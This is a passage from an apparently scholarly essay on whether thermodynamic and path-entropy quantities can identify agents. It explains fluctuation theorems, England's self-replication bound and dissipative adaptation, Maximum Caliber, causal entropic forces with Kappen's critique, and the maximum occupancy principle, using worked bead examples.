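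$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(x\mid y)} = e^{[E(x)-E(y)]/kT} = e^{Q/kT}.$$

The bath gains entropy $Q/T$, so the logarithm of the ratio equals this gain divided by $k$. The derivation uses equilibrium, but England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, stresses that the result also holds for systems relaxing from states arbitrarily far from equilibrium, because it concerns single jumps. He adds that the physicist Gavin Crooks extended it to whole paths of externally driven systems.

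Now let a constant force push the bead around a closed ring of places in water at a fixed temperature, again with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a step with the force. The bead is equally likely to start in any place, so its own entropy doesn't change. Each step with the force then contributes $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the entropy production, and each step against it contributes $-1.10$. Over ten steps the mean is

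$$10 \times \left(\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\right) \times \ln 3 = 10 \times 0.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 5.5.$$

At room temperature this corresponds to about $2.3 \times 10^{-20}$ joules of heat, which comes from the work done by the force. If the bead started from a known place instead, the growing uncertainty about its position would add another 1.7.

The mean entropy production is also the relative entropy between the path law and the law of the reversed paths. For the biased bead it is 7.9 bits, whereas the relative entropy between the biased and unbiased beads is 1.89 bits. Entropy production requires no choice of passive baseline, because the system's own reversed paths serve as the comparison. Korbel and colleagues point out that one can therefore estimate entropy production from recorded paths without knowing the mechanism in detail.

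What the recording captures still matters, as it did for the molecular motor whose fuel consumption the optical tweezers did not detect. According to Kolchinsky, the irreversibility visible in a coarse-grained record often underestimates the true dissipation by many orders of magnitude. A film that looks the same played forwards and backwards is therefore weak evidence that nothing is driving the system.

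### The Crooks and Jarzynski relations

The fluctuation theorems give exact odds for the paths on which entropy production is negative. Suppose someone starts with a system at equilibrium and drives it from one condition to another, for example by stretching a molecule. Let $P_F(W)$ be the probability that this takes work $W$, and let $P_R(-W)$ be the probability that the reverse procedure gives the same amount of work back. The Crooks relation is

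$$\frac{P_F(W)}{P_R(-W)} = e^{(W-\Delta F)/kT},$$

where the free energy difference $\Delta F$ is the work the change would take if done infinitely slowly. The more work a run wastes, the less likely anyone is to see it undone. Multiplying both sides by $P_R(-W)\,e^{-W/kT}$ and summing over all values of $W$ gives the Jarzynski equality:

$$\left\langle e^{-W/kT}\right\rangle = e^{-\Delta F/kT}.$$

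An average over many fast, dissipative runs thus gives an equilibrium free energy difference. Because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, the equality also implies that the mean work is at least $\Delta F$, which is a form of the second law.

For the bead on the ring, $\Delta F$ is zero and all the work becomes heat. Six steps with the force and four against it are $3^2 = 9$ times as probable as four with it and six against. The bead takes more steps against the force than with it in about 2 per cent of runs. These rare runs contribute 92 per cent of the average in Jarzynski's equality, so measuring it takes many runs. Both relations hold only if the person driving the system doesn't adjust the force in response to measurements. With such feedback, they need an extra term for the information from the measurements.

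### Driven systems and the flame

Entropy production offers a sensible way to classify the systems that caused problems for convergence. A gas that has filled its box produces no entropy, and neither does the planet in an idealized orbit, since the reversed orbit obeys the same laws. The ball produces entropy on its way down the bowl. If it weighs ten grams and drops five centimetres, it turns about 0.005 joules into heat, or roughly $10^{18}\,kT$, so nobody will ever see it reabsorb that heat from the bowl and climb back out. Once it stops, it produces no more entropy. A criterion that requires continuing entropy production therefore excludes the ball without appealing to intuition, and includes the bacterium, which has to burn sugar to stay alive.

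It also includes the flame. England estimates that one division of an *E. coli* bacterium gives off $220\,kT$ of heat for each of its 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together, or about $10^{-12}$ watts over a 20-minute division. A candle gives off tens of watts, more than a trillion times as much. The flame also produces more heat per gram, thousands of watts compared with about one for the bacterium, because its few cubic centimetres of hot gas weigh so little. A threshold in watts won't work either, because a resting human being gives off about 100 watts, not much more than a large candle.

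The thermostat passes in winter because heat leaking out through the walls produces most of the entropy. A heater left on at a steady setting would produce about as much, so passing has little to do with being a thermostat. Entropy production reliably separates driven systems from systems at equilibrium, but it doesn't separate the bacterium from the driven bead, because both are driven.

England's treatment of the bacterium makes it difficult to distinguish the bacterium from the flame by the source of the drive. If the system includes the nutrient broth as well as the cell, nothing outside drives it. The broth is slowly relaxing to equilibrium, and growth is a brief episode at the start of that process, long before the bacteria outgrow their container, starve and fall apart. A candle burning in a sealed jar of air also relaxes to equilibrium without an outside drive.

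### England's bound on self-replication

England's aim was to find out how much entropy a living thing must produce in order to copy itself. He compares two macrostates: $\mathbf{I}$, a flask of broth with one bacterium at the start of its division cycle, and $\mathbf{II}$, the same flask with two. Averaging local detailed balance over all the paths from one to the other gives

$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{\pi(\mathbf{I}\to\mathbf{II})}{\pi(\mathbf{II}\to\mathbf{I})},$$

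where $\Delta s_{\text{tot}}$ is the mean entropy production in units of $k$, and $\pi$ is the probability of the transition within a given time. The less likely two bacteria are to turn back into one bacterium and its food, the more entropy replication must produce. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation using deterministic instead of random dynamics and judged it to be based on serious physical ideas.

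Nobody can measure the probability of the reverse transition, so England bounds it from above. A cell that turned back into food would have to break its peptide bonds and turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen. He assumes this is less likely than all its peptide bonds breaking spontaneously in water, where each bond lasts about 600 years on average. For a 20-minute division, and allowing for the second cell's continued growth during that time, he obtains a probability of at most $e^{-6.7\times10^{10}}$. This implies a minimum of about $42\,kT$ of heat per peptide bond. The actual heat is $220\,kT$, so *E. coli* produces less than six times the minimum. A cruder calculation in the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), had given less than three times. The entropy decrease from arranging loose amino acids into proteins is equivalent to less heat, at most $10\,kT$ per bond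 by England's generous estimate.

MIT News described the finding as showing that bacterial replication is nearly as efficient as possible. England is more guarded in the paper, where he notes that the second law might allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same amount of heat, and that slow steps in its chemistry probably limit its growth far more than the second law does.

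For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate $g$ and falls back into its ingredients at rate $\delta$, the bound becomes

$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

A replicator can grow faster if it gives off more heat at the same durability, or if it is less durable at the same heat output. England applies this to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and copies itself by forming a single bond. Because the bond has a half-life of about four years, the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments indicate that it releases about 10. The corresponding bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, so a DNA molecule replicating in the same way would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction supplies. England suggests that this may help explain why RNA came first.

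Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality between macrostates but rejects this application to growth and decay rates. If each replicator had a fixed chance per hour of copying itself and a fixed chance of reverting to its ingredients, the entropy produced in making one replicator would have to exceed $\ln(g/\delta) + \ln n$ when $n$ replicators are present. This bound grows without limit as the population grows, but the entropy produced in making one molecule does not. In the reaction $\text{X} + \text{A} \rightleftharpoons 2\text{X}$, where a replicator X catalyses its own formation, copying happens at a rate proportional to the number of X molecules. The reverse reaction needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate is proportional to the square of that number, and each molecule's chance of reverting rises with the population instead of staying fixed. If single molecules reverted on their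 own at an appreciable rate, thermodynamics would also require them to form without a parent faster than by copying.

Real replicators do each decay at a fixed rate, but they decay into waste, which is a separate process with its own thermodynamics. England's figures for RNA assume that water breaks the bond faster than copying runs in reverse. Kolchinsky cites experiments in which, with enough pyrophosphate (a by-product of copying) in the solution, the reverse reaction took about a minute per nucleotide, against four years for water. *E. coli* cells can die without all their peptide bonds breaking, and about one in 2,000 dies per generation. With that death rate in the formula, the bound requires only $7.6\,kT$ of dissipation, less than a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. England's figure for the actual entropy production is about $3.3\times10^{11}$, so the bound is far too low to be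 a useful estimate for bacteria.

Even if the bound were undisputed, it would not distinguish agents from other physical processes. In the preprint, England remarks that, at the level of microstates, physicists have no grounds to attribute more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to those of the sugar it eats. The replicating "self" appears only when someone classifies the microstates. He imagines a microbiologist who looks at every possible microstate and counts the healthy *E. coli* in each. The same inequality would apply if the microbiologist counted flames instead, since one candle can light another.

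### Dissipative adaptation

England and his colleagues went on to ask which structures matter is likely to form under an external drive. Perunov, Marsland and England presented the theory in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016), and it is now usually known as dissipative adaptation. A version for single microstates follows from local detailed balance. Suppose a system starts in state $i$ while a time-symmetric drive, such as a regular shaking, does work $W$ on it. The relative odds of ending in state $j$ or in state $k$ are

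$$\ln\frac{\pi(i\to j)}{\pi(i\to k)} = -\frac{E_j-E_k}{kT} + \ln\frac{\pi(j\to i)}{\pi(k\to i)} + w_{ij} - w_{ik},$$

where $w_{ij} = -\ln\langle e^{-W/kT}\rangle$, averaged over the paths from $i$ to $j$. The energy term favours low-energy states, as at equilibrium. The ratio of return probabilities favours states that the system can easily leave for its starting point, and so measures how easy the route is. The work terms favour outcomes that the system reaches by absorbing a lot of work, which it then gives off as heat.

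The last of these effects is weaker than the popular claim based on it, that driven matter organizes itself to dissipate. If every path to an outcome absorbs $10\,kT$ of work, $w$ is 10. If half the paths absorb nothing and the other half absorb $20\,kT$, the mean is the same but $w$ is only 0.7, because the paths that absorb the least work dominate the average that gives $w$. The formula also includes only the work absorbed on the way to a state, not how much the state dissipates afterwards.

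*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in the derivation but concludes that one can predict very little with it. The post responds to effective accelerationists, who cite England in support of a thermodynamic bias toward "greater and smarter civilizations". It considers a tree and its soil inside a boundary that only radiation can cross. The tree eventually turns all the sunlight it absorbs into heat, but bare soil would do the same, so the dissipation term gives the tree almost no advantage. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The difference must lie in the other terms, which contain all the details of chemistry. To find out whether silicon-based life could arise on a planet at 200 degrees, one would have to study silicon chemistry,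 and the equation would then add little.

England's group used simulations to look for cases in which the dissipation term does matter. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulated particles that jostle in a fluid and form and break bonds while a periodic force shakes them. The particles tended to form structures that resonated at the force's frequency, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped stabilize them. *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) simulated randomly connected chemical networks in which only rare combinations of concentrations gave access to a strong drive. Over long times, the networks were biased toward states in which the drive was unusually strong or weak.

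These results show that matter can become matched to its surroundings without replication or natural selection. But the experimenters chose the drives, and in the chemical networks they deliberately made the strong drive hard to reach. They didn't show that driven matter in general moves toward greater dissipation. Resonance also isn't evidence of a goal, since a swing absorbs a lot of work when someone pushes it at its natural frequency.

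### Stability depends on the route between states

Decades before England's work, Landauer (1975) argued in *Inadequacy of entropy and entropy derivatives in characterizing the steady state* that one cannot predict the favoured state of a driven system from its entropy or entropy production. He argued that the relative stability of two states depends on the kinetics along the route between them, including places where the system spends hardly any time.

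A bead that can sit in either of two equally deep valleys, separated by a ridge $6\,kT$ high, illustrates the argument. At a uniform temperature, it spends half its time in each valley. Doubling the absolute temperature of only the slope that leads up from the left valley raises the exponential factor in the escape rate from $e^{-6}$ to $e^{-3}$. The bead then escapes from the left valley about 20 times as often as before and ends up spending about 20 times as long in the right valley as in the left. Because the valley floors still have the same depth and temperature, measuring every property of the floors, including their entropy production, would not show which valley was favoured.

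This refutes the claim that the more dissipative state is always the more likely outcome, since a difference in the route can outweigh a difference in the work. It is consistent with England's equation, in which the return probabilities depend on the route. Baiesi and Maes (2018) extended the point to biological function in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. They found conditions under which more dissipation worsens performance in models of molecular motors, circadian clocks and sensory adaptation. *E. coli* relies on sensory adaptation to detect a rise in sugar against different background levels, so a bacterium that dissipated more energy wouldn't necessarily be better at finding food.

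### Definitions of agency based on work and dissipation

The arguments so far did not require England or his critics to define an agent. Others define agents partly by work or dissipation, but they differ on whether entropy production is necessary for agency, sufficient for it, or only a typical sign of it.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, writing on the website Edge, tentatively proposed that a system that can act on its own behalf must be able to replicate and carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a system does work and returns to its original condition, as a steam engine does. No system can keep repeating this cycle at equilibrium, and any cycle that runs at a finite speed produces entropy. So entropy production is in practice necessary for Kauffman's agents, but far from sufficient.

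The two conditions separate agents from other processes mainly in combination. A steam engine completes work cycles but doesn't make steam engines, and a candle flame can light another candle but has no obvious work cycle. The bacterium meets both conditions. A wildfire is harder to classify. Its embers start new fires and its updraught does work on the surrounding air, but whether the air completes a cycle depends on where one draws the boundary. The replication condition also excludes some agents. A mule can't reproduce, yet it plainly acts on its own behalf when it walks to a trough. One could reply that the mule's cells divide, but that would show only that the cells meet the condition.

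An agent's choice affects the future but not the past. Since the microscopic laws have no preferred direction in time, Rovelli argues that this asymmetry must come from an increase in entropy. Before a choice among $N$ alternatives, an observer can't tell which one will happen. Afterwards, the observer can read off $\log_2 N$ bits from the result, and Rovelli holds that this gain in information requires the rise in entropy.

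His model of an agent consists of a hot body that occasionally touches a cold world made of $N$ parts. At each contact, some heat $Q$ passes into one of the parts, which stays warmer than the others for a while. If the agent's temperature is $T_a$ and the world's is $T_w$, the entropy rises by

$$\Delta S = \frac{Q}{T_w} - \frac{Q}{T_a},$$

and this must exceed the information produced. For a choice between two parts at 300 kelvin by an agent at 310 kelvin, $Q$ must be at least $9\times10^{-20}$ joules, about 21 times $kT_w$. Without a temperature difference, no choice is possible.

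Rovelli thus treats entropy production as necessary for an independent agent's choice, and the hot body and cold world as sufficient to model such an agent. Whether entropy production is necessary depends on what counts as a choice. An undriven bead at equilibrium steps left or right at random, and anyone watching learns one bit per step, although the bead produces no entropy. Rovelli could reply that the bead isn't choosing in his sense, because its paths branch toward the past as much as toward the future and it leaves no lasting trace. The sufficiency claim has stranger results. A flickering flame that warms one pocket of cold air and then another fits the model, as does a hot stone rolling about among cold pebbles. A chess computer does not, because its rules determine its move, and in Rovelli's account such a choice produces no entropy. He can accept all this because he regards agency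 as a way of describing things that leaves out some physical links, but his account is too weak for anyone who wants to distinguish a chess player from a hot stone. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) classifies it as a weak characterization and proposes a stronger one.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, puts irreversibility in a denominator. He defines a system's intelligence as

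$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}},$$

the goal-directed work it brings about for each nat of information it irreversibly processes (a nat is 1.44 bits). To obtain $W_{\text{causal}}$, he adds up the downstream changes in the environment and subtracts what would have happened if the system's boundary had been passive. A system that erases nothing has $I_{\text{irr}} = 0$ and no finite score, so some irreversibility is necessary. But more of it is worse. If two devices bring about the same work and one processes 10 nats while the other processes 100, the frugal one scores ten times as high. Ranking systems by their total entropy production could therefore put them in the opposite order.

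The subtraction prevents a bystander from being credited with an avalanche that would have happened anyway. But a stone that sets off the avalanche still gets credit, because the measure is high for small interventions with large consequences. Fagan can exclude the stone by counting only work that serves a goal, but he says that the goals are "externally specified". If an analyst assigns a candle flame the goal of melting wax, the flame can also have a score. The measure may be useful for comparing machines built for a known task, but we can't use it to determine whether a system has goals of its own.

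Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, uses "entropy" in a different, information-theoretic sense. He wants an agent's motivations to affect its behaviour in their own right, rather than being another name for processes in its body. He proposes that when an agent is involved in what it does, the material basis of its bodily states doesn't fully determine them, and he calls this an irruption. An observer can't see the motivation but should see physiological activity become less predictable, so Froese expects irruptions to raise this entropy, for example in brain recordings.

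Here, unpredictability is expected to accompany agency, but it isn't sufficient evidence of it. A faulty electrode also makes a recording less predictable, and ordinary physical causes that weren't measured could equally explain a rise in neural entropy. Unpredictability also differs from entropy production, and the two can rank systems in opposite orders. Over ten steps, the undriven bead has 10 bits of path entropy and produces no thermodynamic entropy, while the driven bead is more predictable, with 8.11 bits of path entropy, and produces $5.5\,k$ of thermodynamic entropy.

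## Path entropy as a mark of agency

People have looked for agency at both extremes of path entropy. Some think an agent's future is unusually constrained, because the agent steers toward what it wants. Others think an intelligent system acts to keep many futures open. Work on both ideas often assigns each path a probability that depends exponentially on some quantity. This exponential form follows from a rule of inference that applies to any process, so it doesn't show that a system prefers some paths to others, even though it can look that way.

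### Maximum Caliber

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed Maximum Caliber, a rule for choosing a path law when we know very little. Suppose we know only the average $a$ of some quantity $A(\gamma)$ that depends on the whole path. Many path laws have this average, and the rule is to choose the one with the largest path entropy, because any other choice would assume something we don't know.

To find that law, we maximize $-\sum P\ln P$ under two constraints: the probabilities must sum to 1, and the average of $A$ must be $a$. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, $\mu$ and $\lambda$, the derivative with respect to every $P(\gamma)$ has to vanish:

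$$-\ln P(\gamma) - 1 + \mu + \lambda A(\gamma) = 0.$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$P(\gamma) = \frac{e^{\lambda A(\gamma)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_\gamma e^{\lambda A(\gamma)}.$$

The factor $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the known average fixes $\lambda$ through $d\ln Z/d\lambda = a$.

Suppose we know only that a bead takes 7.5 of its ten steps to the right on average. Then $A$ is the number of steps to the right, $r$, and $Z = (1+e^\lambda)^{10}$. The average is 7.5 when $e^\lambda = 3$, so each path has probability $3^r/4^{10}$. This is the law of the biased bead, which has 8.11 bits of path entropy. A different law sends the bead right ten times with probability 3/4 and left ten times with probability 1/4. It has the same average but only 0.81 bits of path entropy, and to choose it we would have to assume that every step repeats the first.

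The path law that has the required average of $A$ and departs least from a passive baseline $Q$ in relative entropy is $P(\gamma) = Q(\gamma)\,e^{\lambda A(\gamma)}/Z$. It is called a tilted path law because it reweights the baseline in favour of paths that score high on $A$.

The derivation doesn't depend on the kind of system. It applies equally to bacteria, traffic and beads on a slope, and it can give wrong answers for any of them. If real beads always repeated their first step, the rule would predict their paths badly until someone added this correlation as a further constraint. A positive $\lambda$ shows that the average of $A$ is higher than it would be without the constraint, but not why it is higher.

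Georgiev (2026), in *Exact Evolution Law for Action-Weighted Path Ensembles and the Dynamics of Self-Organization*, uses the same exponential form to describe how systems become organized. He weights each path by $e^{-\beta I(\gamma)}$, where $I$ is the path's stochastic action, a kind of cost, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the system favours cheap paths. If only $\beta$ changes with time, the average action obeys

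$$\frac{d\langle I\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{d\beta}{dt}\,\mathrm{Var}(I).$$

If each step the biased bead takes to the left has a cost of 1, the average total cost of ten steps is 2.5 and the variance is 1.875. If $\beta$ rises by 0.1 a minute, the average total cost initially falls by about 0.19 a minute.

Georgiev defines self-organization as a fall in the average action that comes from feedback within the system. If someone outside the system adjusts $\beta$, he calls the fall controlled evolution. His example of self-organization is a colony of foraging ants. Ants that find food leave pheromone on their trail, the pheromone draws other ants onto the efficient routes, and evaporation keeps $\beta$ from growing without limit.

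The equation follows from the exponential weighting alone. Georgiev calls it kinematic rather than mechanistic, since it describes how the average responds to a change in $\beta$ but not what causes the change. Cooling the water around a bead on a slope would also raise $\beta$. The requirement of internal feedback excludes a bead that somebody else cools, but the requirement was not meant to pick out agents. Georgiev's examples of self-organization include convection currents and chemical oscillations as well as insect colonies and neural networks, and his law applies to all of them in the same way.

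### Tightly constrained futures

One informal proposal, which its author calls a "shower thought", identifies agents by how tightly their present constrains their future. We start with all the paths a system might follow, assuming as little as possible about its state and surroundings. We then look for a simple probability distribution that separates a plausible set of paths from an implausible one, with a sharp drop in probability, which the author calls a plausibility gap, between the least likely plausible path and the most likely implausible path. The smaller the plausible set is relative to the set of all paths, the more tightly constrained the system is. On this proposal, agents are very tightly constrained, inanimate things have hardly any plausible set, and humans fall somewhere in the middle.

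The biased bead has no such gap. Each additional step uphill makes a path a third as probable, so the drop is a factor of three wherever we divide plausible paths from implausible ones. But if we make the slope steep enough that the odds of a step downhill are 1,000 to 1, the path with ten steps downhill has a probability of 99 per cent, and every other path is at least 1,000 times less likely. The steeper slope produces a plausibility gap without making the bead any more of an agent.

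The planet is a worse case, because by this criterion it is far more of an agent than the bacterium. The planet has only one possible path, so the plausible set is as small as it can be and the gap is as large as it can be. The bacterium has many likely paths even as it moves toward sugar.

One could defend the proposal on the grounds that it starts from ignorance about the system's state and surroundings. If the future must stay narrow whatever the starting point and disturbances, the planet fails the test, as does Flint's satellite. But this is the convergence test again, and the ball in the bowl passes it.

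Using low path entropy to identify agents may be a mistake. Optimizers, as Yudkowsky describes them, have predictable outcomes but unpredictable intermediate steps, so their path entropy can be high.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) make the opposite, better-known proposal in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They suggest that adaptive behaviour comes from a tendency to keep many future paths accessible, and they express this tendency as a force.

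They adapted it from ordinary entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched polymer. In a chain of ten links, each pointing left or right, only one arrangement has all ten pointing right, but ten have a single link reversed, which makes the chain two links shorter. Random jostling therefore tends to shorten a fully stretched chain. In general, the entropic force is $F = T\,\nabla S$, the temperature times the rate at which entropy increases with position.

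Wissner-Gross and Freer replace the number of present arrangements with the diversity of future paths. For a system that starts in state $x$, they define the causal path entropy over a time $\tau$ as

$$S_c(x,\tau) = -k\sum_\gamma P(\gamma\mid x)\ln P(\gamma\mid x),$$

where the sum runs over the paths of duration $\tau$ that begin at $x$ (they write it as an integral, since their paths are continuous). The causal entropic force is

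$$F(x,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_x S_c(x,\tau).$$

The horizon $\tau$ sets how far ahead the paths extend, and the causal path temperature $T_c$ sets how strongly the system moves toward states with more diverse futures. The force disappears if the horizon is zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if the system and its environment are deterministic, so it does not act on an idealized planet.

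A bead in a row of five places between two walls shows how the formula works. At each tick the bead moves left or right with equal probability, except at the ends, where it always bounces inward off the wall. With a horizon of two ticks, its path entropy is 1 bit from either end, 1.5 bits from the places next to the ends, and 2 bits from the centre. The force therefore points toward the centre. If $T_c$ is ten times the temperature of the surrounding water, the half-bit difference between neighbouring places makes the odds 32 to 1 in favour of the bead moving inward. With a horizon of one tick, the three inner places all have 1 bit, so a bead at any of them isn't pushed toward the centre.

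Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. The simplest was a particle in a two-dimensional box, which moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Another was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. They argue that swinging the pole to any other angle takes less energy when it starts upright. A whirling pole could also reach many angles, but mostly while spinning in one direction.

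The other two simulations imitated tests that researchers give to animals. In a tool-use puzzle, a large disc could not fit into a narrow tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which dislodged the first, and could then push the freed disc about. In a cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each reach one end of a string wound around a bar. The bar carried a third disc, which neither could reach. Pulling on both ends at once worked far better than pulling on one. The two discs lined up and pushed down on the ends together, bringing the third disc within reach, although the force on each was calculated independently.

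Wissner-Gross and Freer report that complicated behaviour appeared only when the horizon was longer than the system's characteristic time, such as the time the pole takes to fall through a semicircle, and $kT_c$ was larger than the system's characteristic energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. For a real pole half a metre long that weighs 100 grams, this energy is about half a joule, so $T_c$ would have to be more than $10^{22}$ kelvin and can't be the temperature of the pole or its surroundings.

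### Something has to evaluate the future

Molecules strike the polymer at random, and it drifts into the shorter arrangements because there are more of them, so it doesn't need any information about its possible arrangements. The temperature in the formula is the temperature of the molecules that strike it.

Nothing comparable pushes the particle to the centre of the box. Away from the walls, it undergoes the same collisions off-centre as it would at the centre. The two positions differ only in the particle's possible future collisions with the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge a difference from ordinary diffusion, in which the particle's average position drifts toward the centre but its most likely position stays where it started. Their simulated particle moves to the centre because a computer calculates its possible futures and applies the force.

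They suggest that a real system could do this by learning a model of its world, using the model to sample future histories, and estimating the force from those samples. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) likewise describes an agent that estimates causal path entropy at its present location, builds a map of its surroundings, and follows the gradient. This is a reasonable design for an agent, but it requires a memory, a predictive model and a way to turn the result into motion. If a system needs all this before the force can act on it, the force can't explain how physics gives rise to agents.

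*How life and death spring from disorder* (2017) points out that the simulated discs benefit from some information about the future, which living things generally don't get. Wissner-Gross said at the time that he was working on a "practical, biologically plausible, mechanism" for the force.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance, which avoids the problem. If we know nothing about which path an animal will take, we should give all its available future paths equal probability, as Maximum Caliber does when no average is constrained. The probability of each next move then depends on how many paths begin with it. If a fork leads to one path on the left and three on the right, we should expect the animal to turn right three times out of four.

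The prediction fails for a bead that steps left or right at random, because the bead goes each way half the time whatever lies beyond the fork. If an animal turned right, toward the more open side, three times out of four, then unlike the bead's steps, its turns would depend on what lies beyond the fork. But this dependence needn't involve foresight, because a draught blowing to the right could push a passive particle that way just as often.

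### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that in the systems Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated, the force given by their formula should be zero. If each state depends only on the one before, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the single steps, averaged over the states the system passes through. In the simulated systems, random kicks with a Gaussian distribution supply the uncertainty in each step. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance $\nu$ is

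$$s = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\nu) + \tfrac12,$$

which depends on its width and not on its centre. Gravity, springs and the angle of the pole shift the centre of the distribution. If the kicks have the same strength everywhere, the width stays the same, every step adds the same entropy, and the total is equal for all starting states. There is no gradient for the system to follow.

Kappen argues that walls don't provide one in the simulations, although they did for the bead in its row of five places. The simulated collisions are elastic, so each path that bounces is a mirror image of one that doesn't, and the entropy is unchanged. The bead's result depends on what we record. From an end place, it can move inward directly, or it can try to go outward and bounce. If we record only its place, these count as one path. If we also record whether it hit the wall, they count as two. Every step then adds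 1 bit, the path entropy over two ticks is 2 bits from every place, and the force vanishes, even though the bead moves in the same way. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths include momentum as well as position, which is normally enough to tell whether a particle has bounced.

Kappen allows for an exception when some of a system's variables are hidden, because the record is then no longer Markovian and his argument doesn't apply. He thinks hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results but not the particle in the box or the balanced pole, and he notes that the original paper doesn't mention them. If he is right, the force in the simpler simulations came from something the formula doesn't specify, perhaps how the program distinguished sampled paths from one another.

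Treating time as continuous doesn't solve the problem, because the path entropy then has no finite value. One can use relative entropy instead. Kappen shows that it does depend on the starting state, so it might produce the reported force. But the force would then depend on a chosen passive baseline, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one and had seemed not to need one.

### Other critics and a partial defence

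In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) says he had published the main relations a decade earlier, in a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body. His formula has the same form, a temperature multiplied by the gradient of an entropy. But his entropy is a sum over the states a system can be in, so the resulting force is closer to the pull of the polymer than to a force that depends on future paths.

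In *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) called the theory's physics "make-believe", because no physical law makes an unaided cart balance a pole, and because a gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box. They also doubted that intelligent creatures always keep their options open. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes, and people who marry give up options deliberately without being irrational. One could say that the ape gains options by eating, but Marcus and Davis expected that defenders would need a new account of what counts as an option for each case. They added that although nobody gave the simulated discs a goal, the right behaviour emerged only because of how each simulation was set up.

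A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a forum discussion, made a similar objection to the tool-use puzzle. One can run the simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The commenter argued that much of a real creature's intelligence would lie in choosing what to maximize to get the result it wants.

Philip Ball at first objected to the *New Yorker* article, but in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he conceded part of its case while defending the paper as physics. He argued that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule, and learn from the answer which features of a phenomenon are essential. He thought the paper was modest and the exaggeration was in a video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, which compared the discs to real animals and promised applications from stock trading to agriculture.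 Ball also quotes Davis's suggestion that the two sides disagree because physicists value a single equation that produces something like intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers care about how much a theory can explain or compute.

Ball's defence is a persuasive argument that the simulations are interesting whether or not any real particle behaves this way. But it doesn't answer Kappen's objection that the stated rule wouldn't produce the behaviour even in an invented world.

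Another participant in the forum discussion, whose research group works with the computer scientist Daniel Polani, considered the idea essentially identical to *empowerment*, which the group had studied for years. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between its next few actions and the state they lead to. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. However, the two ideas differ. If random gusts of wind threw the agent into one of the eight states regardless of what it did, its future would be just as varied, but its empowerment would be zero.

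### The maximum occupancy principle

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose a theory of behaviour that involves no physical force. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that the goal of behaviour is to go through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible. Food and other rewards matter only because they let an agent keep moving.

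They first show how to measure this variety. Suppose a step of probability $p$ earns a gain $C(p)$. The gain should be larger for less probable steps, and it should vary smoothly with $p$. The expected gain from a path of two steps should also equal the sum of the expected gains from each step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only one function meets these conditions, apart from the choice of the positive constant $k$:

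$$C(p) = -k\ln p.$$

The average gain is then entropy. A simpler function such as $1-p$ breaks the rule that the gains from independent events add up to the gain from the whole sequence. Two fair coin tosses would each give a gain of 1/2, for a total of 1, but each sequence of two tosses has a probability of 1/4 and would give a gain of only 3/4.

The theorem determines which formula to use to measure occupancy in this way, but it isn't evidence that animals try to maximize occupancy.

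The value of a state $s$ is the entropy that an agent starting there can expect in future:

$$V(s) = \left\langle \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\rho^t\left[\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\right]\right\rangle.$$

$H(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the uncertainty about the state that follows. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. This $\beta$ is different from Georgiev's. The discount factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less. A dead agent can only stay in the same state, so death has a value of zero.

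A Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next. For the best possible behaviour it is

$$V^*(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_a \exp\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\beta H(S'\mid s,a) + \rho\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\right]\right\}.$$

The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to its exponential term. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has a single solution and that an iterative calculation reaches it from any positive starting values.

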